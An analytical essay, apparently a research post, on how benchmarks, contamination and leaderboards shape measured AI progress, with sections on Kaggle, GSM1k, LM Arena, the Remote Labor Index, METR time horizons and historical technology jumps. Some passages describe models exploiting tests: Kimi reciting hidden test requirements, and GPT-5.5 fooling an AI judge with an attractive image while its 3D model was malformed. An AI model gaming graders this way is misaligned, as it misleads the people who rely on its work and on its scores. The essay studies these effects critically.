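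Many people assumed that entrants were overfitting on Kaggle, where they see their scores on one hidden test during a contest and organisers score them on another at the end. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited these contests as clear evidence of overfitting. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues later compared the two scores in about a hundred of the contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports.

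Real entrants are trying to solve the problem, so most changes that raise the public score also raise the final one. Having many possible answers also gives some protection against overfitting, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 labels is almost never right, so entrants can gain little by exploiting lucky guesses.

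Overfitting of this kind still happens on a small scale. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for a program's best settings and found it in about 40 percent of them. But the Kaggle study makes it unlikely that entrants in such contests mostly learned to fit the test.

### Language models and leaked tests

The good results for ImageNet and Kaggle do not automatically carry over to language models. The image programs in those studies learned from a fixed set of pictures, and Kaggle entrants never saw the hidden answers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where the questions and answers of public benchmarks also appear. Researchers call it "contamination" when test material appears in training data. Contamination affects scores far more directly than repeated tuning does, because the model can memorise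 the answers.

*CoEval* (2026) showed that contamination can reverse a ranking. The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100 percent on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74 and GPT-4o mini scored 81. The experiment was deliberately extreme and doesn't show how often real models have the same problem.

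Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Reviewers discarded any problem for which a second person got a different answer, and 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems passed this and later checks.

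The new set, GSM1k, appears to match the old one closely. People asked to pick the one new problem out of a group of five were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Harder problems are therefore unlikely to explain why a model did worse on the new set.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, including nearly every version in the Phi and Mistral families. The scores of the leading models of the time barely fell. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. Still, Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, had learned some arithmetic and not just memorised answers, since it solved more than half of the new problems.

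Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models score as well on new problems because they can solve them, even if they have also seen the original test. The only Mistral model whose score did not drop was the largest, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that one alone. If Zhang and colleagues are right, contamination distorts scores most when a test is near the limit of a model's ability. The GSM1k result for leading models is now of limited use, because school arithmetic no longer challenges them.

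Leading models seem to have memorized parts of some public tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to reconstruct parts of test items that were hard to infer from the rest. All three succeeded substantially more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This is evidence that the models had been exposed to the existing benchmarks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from that exposure.

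More direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examined four publicly released base models in November. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out that item's full question and reference answer almost character for character when neither was in the input.

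ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in one case copied a spelling mistake from the original. It also reproduced 80 percent of GSM8k. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and less than 1 percent of GSM8k. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmark scores, marking all of its leaked items wrong.

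| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the adjusted averages, but these are too low to be estimates of ability. They are calculated as if a model could not have solved any question it had memorised. ERNIE's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, falls from 100 to under 4, which is surely far below what it can do. But even if memorisation accounted for just over a third of the four models' credit for leaked items, Hy3-preview would be ahead of ERNIE.

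The problem also affects coding assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test that other researchers had made by slightly changing 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8 percent on the original tasks and 62.5 percent on the changed ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, but still scored higher than DeepSeek on both versions. Some of the drop may not be overfitting, because the changed tasks may be somewhat harder, and nobody appears to have used human solvers to match the difficulty of the two versions, as Zhang and colleagues did.

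A second experiment is harder to explain away. One task asked for music in the style of a Bach chorale, and a hidden test checked that each of the four voices stayed within a certain range. The instructions did not give the ranges, but when the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it stated all four ranges correctly. During normal work, Kimi mentioned such hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous version. An automated judge identified these cases, and a few may be sensible guesses.

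These results are recent, but they cover only four base models and two programming assistants, none of them among the strongest closed models. They show that a high score on an old public benchmark may overstate a model's ability, but not that recent progress in general is illusory. The strongest results in mathematics, for instance, include a perfect olympiad score on a newly written exam.

Keeping new questions private solves part of the problem, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about this in evaluations where an organisation hides some or all of its method. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, which is a reasonable compromise because the questions stay secret while they are useful and others can check them later.

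### A leaderboard with new questions every day

A developer can gain an undeserved rank on LM Arena without seeing any test in advance, even though the site looks well protected from contamination because the people who vote on answers also write the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

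Choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. If 27 versions are equally good and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. In a small trial, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

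Arena, the organisation behind the site, disputed the size of the effect, replying that the two ratings were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a company that picks its highest score is exploiting such chance differences. Arena's stronger argument is that a published model continues to receive votes, which gradually correct a score that started high by chance. Arena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and that the gain then shrinks towards zero.

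Singh and colleagues give higher figures from a simulation, but their paper reports them inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena also objects that they chose the spread of the simulated models arbitrarily. Arena's lower estimate seems more credible for a model that has been public for a while, though many headlines appear in the first few days. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address selective publication. Arena has since said that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the model's rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive.

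Most of the researchers on the study worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. They disclosed this and said their experience as entrants had prompted the investigation.

### From the test to practical work

Private testing can produce a false ranking, but the same study also found a gain that was probably real, though narrow. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of its comparisons, while the copy trained on a mixture with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent.

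The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, meanwhile fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. The training had made the model better at the kind of conversation that Arena users judge, but not more knowledgeable. Arena objects that another AI model judged these answers, so the result may not hold for human voters. A multiple-choice test is also a poor measure of practical work. Someone who wants a pleasant chat assistant may find the improvement in conversation more useful than an extra point on MMLU.

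In a rare attempt to estimate how far a contest's gains reached ordinary users, Rowe and colleagues surveyed text search researchers for their assessment of TREC. On average, the researchers thought people could find what they wanted on the web in 2009 in about half the time it took in 1999, and they credited TREC with 32 percent of the improvement.

This estimate is an informed opinion about what would otherwise have happened. It comes from people who had nearly all used TREC's data, in a study that NIST commissioned. It also seems high given the stagnant scores that Armstrong and colleagues found over much of the same period, although web search depended on much more than those old collections measured. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had revived research on search, but that its influence on web search weakened from the early 2000s because search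 companies were working with far larger collections.

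## Comparing tasks that had a focusing device with tasks that had none

Crossing times from games and benchmarks may be too short to apply to tasks that nobody has turned into a contest. We could check this by comparing crossing times for both kinds of task, but hardly anyone has timed a task that had no focusing device.

### Crossing times on three clocks

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* covers chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. All five had public contests or matches. For example, the draughts program Chinook played for the world title in 1992, StarCraft programs have had a yearly tournament since 2010, and Kaggle ran a retinopathy contest in 2015. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds image labelling. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the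 same question, adds limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

The top and bottom of the human range mean something different for each task.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Early focusing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A rating of 800 | A rating of 2882, the human record | Yearly tournament, 1970 |
| Go | A human beginner, by informed guesses | The world's top-ranked player | Ing Prize, mid-1980s |
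| Limit hold 'em | A "better than average" player | A program that people cannot beat | Match against champions, 1984 |
| ImageNet | 81 percent, the median of five volunteers | 94.9 percent, the better of two trained annotators | ImageNet contest, 2010 |

The ImageNet marks are the weakest. The five volunteers, some of them friends of the researchers, scored between 74 and 89 percent with no time limit. The 2011 contest winner already matched the worst volunteer, and counting from then would make the crossing four years instead of three. The best volunteer stayed ahead until 2013 or 2014, which would shorten the crossing to one or two years.

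The top human score comes from an annotator who had practised on only a few hundred pictures, so the range of human performance is probably narrower than in chess. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same annotator's error rate as average and sets the top of the range at half that rate. Programs reached that level in 2017.

Where the clock starts matters even more than how one defines an expert.

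| Task | Years from the first program | Years from the bottom of the range | Years from the early device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49 | 49 | 36 |
| Go | 49 | Over 30 | About 32 |
| Limit hold 'em | 32 | More than 18 | 31 |
| ImageNet | At least 17 | 3 | 5 |

Chess took 16 times as long as image labelling if we count from the bottom of the human range, but at most three times as long if we count from the first program. The launch of the ImageNet contest is also a poor starting point, because an earlier image contest, Pascal VOC, began in 2005. Starting there would double the ImageNet figure to ten years.

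Chess and Go had tournaments or prizes for much of the time and still took decades, so a focusing device doesn't guarantee a quick crossing. The first programs for these four tasks appeared over 41 years, between 1957 and 1998, but machines passed the top of the human range in all four within 11 years, between 2006 and 2017. Perhaps faster computers and better learning methods brought all four within reach at about the same time, and the length of each crossing depends mostly on how early people started.

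Part of that pattern is an artefact of when people drew up the lists. A list from 2020 can include a task that programmers first attempted in 1998 only if machines completed it within 22 years, whereas chess could have taken up to 63 years and still been included. Tasks that started late and are progressing slowly are missing because machines haven't completed them yet.

### Tasks that nobody scored

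Tasks without a shared measure are missing from timings of AI progress because they leave no series of scores to track. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to time progress in five areas of skill, including visual art and dexterity, but it mostly compared people and machines in words instead. For some tasks, researchers had tested programs only against experts, so nobody could say when the programs had passed beginners.

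A researcher could build a test for a neglected task today, but publishing it may draw developers to the task. Researchers can get around this by running old programs on the new test, as Cornell's researchers did with their text search program. This is fairly easy with language models, because many old ones still run, but it works less well with robots, because people take old ones apart.

Another way to study a task without a focusing device is to keep the task secret. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a set of puzzles drawn from a game that the organisation doesn't name. AI systems have improved at them, although it seems unlikely that anyone trained the systems on this game. This is good evidence that some progress on a task happens without a device aimed at it. A comparison would also need the rate of improvement on similar puzzles from a famous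 game, which the article does not give.

### The Remote Labor Index

Most freelance work was largely neglected until October 2025, when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) turned 240 freelance-style projects into a benchmark. Most of the projects came from workers on the freelancing site Upwork. The benchmark covers 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

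At launch, the best agent completed six of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 38 projects, or 15.8 percent, for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) dates that update to July and gives the figure as 16.1 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

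In percentage points, progress seems to have become almost four times as fast after July. But a score near zero has to move slowly at first, even if ability is rising steadily. Converting the scores to odds allows for this. A success rate of 2.5 percent means odds of 1 to 39, 15.8 percent means about 1 to 5.3, and 41.3 percent means about 1 to 1.4. The acceleration is much smaller on this measure, with the odds growing by roughly 28 percent a month up to July and 39 percent a month afterwards.

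There are some signs that focus contributed. A year after its launch, the index already appears in a leading company's product announcement, so at least one developer wants to do well on it. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) singled out the gain on the index as large and noted that some other benchmarks barely moved. Anthropic may have trained the model for this kind of work, but the gain may instead have stood out because the index had plenty of room left for improvement, or because a larger model has an advantage mainly on long, difficult jobs.

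A better test set-up also raised the scores. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours a project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The previous best score, 4.17 percent, came from a different set-up, and the Center did not report scores for older models in the new one. In the new set-up, Fable 5 still scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 a project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.

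The case for general progress rests partly on the index being hard to practise on. The builders keep 230 of the projects private, and people have to mark the results. The Center tried an AI judge, which ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.25 percent from human evaluators. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed. A developer who tuned a system every hour against such a judge would partly be training it to produce misleading pictures.

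Developers therefore had little opportunity to use the hill climbing that helped speech recognition to raise the official score, but the score still rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. General progress and companies' wish to sell agents that do office work, which predates the index, probably explain most of the rise. Scores on the index don't separate the effect of focusing on a kind of work from the effect of focusing on a benchmark for it.

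Running models from before October 2025 in the new set-up would help show whether the launch made a difference, because nobody can have aimed them at an unpublished index. If the odds were already rising by a quarter or more each month, the launch made little difference. The automation rate is too coarse to measure that trend, since a weak model might complete three projects or six by luck. Mazeika and colleagues also use an Elo rating based on which of two agents' work comes closer to completing a project, which could show progress among systems that almost always fail.

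The index doesn't yield a traversal time either. It has a top mark, set by the professional who did each job, but no beginner mark, because it includes no attempts by untrained people. It also leaves out work that involves physical labour, talking to other people or waiting to see the result, so the hardest tasks to score still have no curve. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

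### Trends across kinds of task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. The model's odds of success on a task are e^(β·log₂(h/t)), where h is the horizon, t is the time a person needs and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β is about 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon should complete about 35 percent of two-hour tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks.

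METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied versions of this to nine benchmarks and to Tesla's driving software.

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
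| Tesla's self-driving | Measured separately | About 20 months |

Models were far worse at operating computers than at mathematics, but improved about as fast. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or roughly two years of progress if each doubling takes four months. If neglected tasks behave like this, they will follow the famous ones with a delay, and progress on famous tasks will be a reasonable guide to how fast models improve on neglected ones, though not to how well they perform them at a given time.

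Self-driving does not fit the pattern of the other tasks. Its time horizon doubled about every 20 months, which amounts to eightfold growth in five years, whereas a doubling time of three months would amount to about a millionfold. Self-driving was also the only case that did not come from a benchmark, but that may not explain the difference, because companies had worked on it for well over a decade with plenty of money and private measures. Driving may be harder to improve because the software has to control a heavy machine among people. METR also had to use a separate method to measure it.

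METR warns that people may choose benchmarks in areas that are about to see progress. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, so developers can train models on similar ones by trial and error. Management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the nine benchmarks.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

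Measuring tasks by human working time also doesn't work everywhere. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no more likely to fail at projects that had taken professionals longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Working time therefore can't be used as a common scale to compare contest tasks with all the others.

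### From test scores to office work

In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave AI models work that their own organisation does regularly, and marked it by the standards they apply to people (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that they tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the marking criteria on average. An article that meets only two-thirds of an editor's requirements isn't ready to publish. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested the next month, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee.

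Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic effects. Benchmark builders often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without comparing either with people. They also pick tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train for the test. Testing models on new questions of the same kind would reveal the effect of that training, but not the effect of choosing easily marked tasks. METR found that performance falls substantially when evaluators judge software work as a whole instead of running automatic checks on it.

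These gaps in performance are weak evidence of how fast models improve. Mantell and Stewart also report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Scores on Epoch's office tasks might rise just as quickly, and publishing the results could help.

Some benchmark builders now openly choose fields by how much they expect AI to matter there. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and law. The benchmark leaves out government and real estate because its builders expect the most advanced models to have less effect there. That is sensible for tracking those models, but a forecaster who used such a benchmark to estimate the average pace of AI progress would miss the fields where progress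 may well be slower.

### Jumps in other technologies

There are few neglected AI tasks to examine, so older technologies may help. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. For example, if a trend stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 a year, a leap to 800 five years later would be 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

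Twenty of the trends had a jump equal to at least ten years' progress at the earlier rate. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century's progress that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures overstate how common jumps are in technology generally. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and ImageNet error rates, had no jump of ten years or more. The ImageNet result is weak evidence because the trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

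One of the ten events won a prize. Before the First World War, the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, offered a large sum for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. It suspended the offer during the war and renewed it afterwards, and several crews competed. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. This was a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the rate ship speeds had been improving.

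The size of the jump does not measure what the prize achieved. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed did not affect this record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When one could, 16 years of improvement in speed entered the record at once. The desert races also had a pass mark that hid earlier progress. If the prize brought the flight forward by five years, then without it the jump would have come in 1924 and would still have been about 346 years.

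The project's spreadsheet has a column for scoring, from 0 to 5, whether a large spike in effort caused each jump. The column appears to be mostly empty, so the study doesn't show how often effort was responsible. The clearest candidate is the atomic bomb, which gave explosives a jump of about 7,000 years after a programme that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. But physicists had also just discovered a new source of energy that releases its power only above a critical mass, and no amount of money would have produced such a jump a decade earlier.

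The researchers left open whether trends are smoother when more people are trying directly to improve them, but their figures suggest they may be. They divided measures of products into features, such as the size of a ship, and measures close to the product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Features had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.3 for main-purpose measures. People presumably work hardest on the main purpose and make each small improvement as it becomes possible, while a feature such as ship size can be neglected until somebody decides to build a much larger ship.

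But the main-purpose figure is based on only six trends and two jumps. The features figure is also inflated, because one tower can cause jumps in several overlapping height records.

### What smooth and jumpy trends imply for AI

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made bet-like forecasts about the olympiad, and the result went only slightly in Yudkowsky's favour. They draw opposite lessons from such histories. Christiano expects AI to follow the smooth cases, because when a technology is valuable and many people are working on it, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version before anybody builds a transformative one. In his view, jumps happened mostly where few people had been trying or where the first version hardly mattered. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, for example, was a great novelty but had little effect on the economy for years.

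Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may be more like a chain reaction. A pile of uranium just below the critical mass does very little, and adding a little more does not make it slightly explosive. If AI needs several abilities together before it can improve itself or outthink people, nobody can tell from a smooth curve of test scores when it will reach that point. Aircraft speed also rose fairly smoothly, but someone watching only the record of Atlantic crossings would have seen nothing until 1919.

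The disagreement is partly about whether AI still contains a surprise as large as fission. Past trends can't settle that, but they can give a starting estimate. The trends AI Impacts studied each had about 0.001 large, clear jumps a year on average, which implies a 3 percent chance of one over a 30-year crossing. The modern rate is probably higher, because that average includes trends with long, uneventful early histories and most of the jumps came after 1800. Even someone who thought a field had a one in four chance of a huge jump at some time in its history could reasonably think a jump just as AI reaches human level is much less likely.

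If heavy effort makes trends smoother, as Christiano's argument requires, then progress on contest tasks such as chess and ImageNet should look smoother than progress on work that nobody has been trying to automate. Greenblatt's point about researchers who stop just above the old record would widen that difference. Performance on a neglected task might stay near zero for years, then jump when a company takes an interest or a general model happens to become good enough at it. The people doing that work would get less warning than the chess record suggests, even if the whole crossing, counted from the first attempt, took longer.

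Smooth progress can also be fast. The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index grew at a fairly even rate, yet the best system went from six successful projects to about 99 in little over a year. A government or profession waiting for a sudden jump could miss a change of that size while it was happening.

### A comparison that would settle more

A trial with public scores for some tasks and secret scores for the rest would be more informative if the tasks came in matched pairs. Proteins and RNA are close to a matched pair, but they differ in how much data exists. Freelance work offers more possible pairs. For example, researchers could choose two kinds of design job with similar prices, similar amounts of example work online and similar scores for today's models, then create a public leaderboard for only one of them.

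The start date has to follow a rule that the researchers publish beforehand, such as the first time a system matches the median score of 50 untrained people. The end date could be the first time a system matches the best of 50 professionals. Using the same rule for both tasks in a pair would stop anyone from making the time between the two levels look short by choosing a convenient contest as the start. The researchers could also run archived models on both tests to see whether performance on the two had been improving at the same pace before the leaderboard appeared.

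Measuring effort would be harder. Researchers would need to know not only the number of entrants but also how many people worked on each task and how much developers spent on computing and example data. AI companies hold those figures and have little reason to share them. Without them, researchers could not tell whether a faster crossing meant that the leaderboard drew in effort or that the task was easier than its partner.

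The comparison would also need many pairs of tasks. If luck alone typically makes one task in a pair take twice as long as the other, it would take about 25 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a device that makes crossings one and a half times as fast. Only a handful of crossings are on record, so even perfectly matched pairs could reveal only a very large effect.

Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose model trained to do well on a programming leaderboard may also get better at the unlisted design job. The study would then find no effect, even though the leaderboard had sped up progress on both tasks. Benchmark scores may rise together because companies work separately on each area or because the scores share some underlying general ability, and Epoch AI considers both explanations. Comparing paired tasks could detect the separate work. To find out how much a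 focusing device contributes to general ability, researchers would have to compare whole models whose developers had aimed at different benchmarks.
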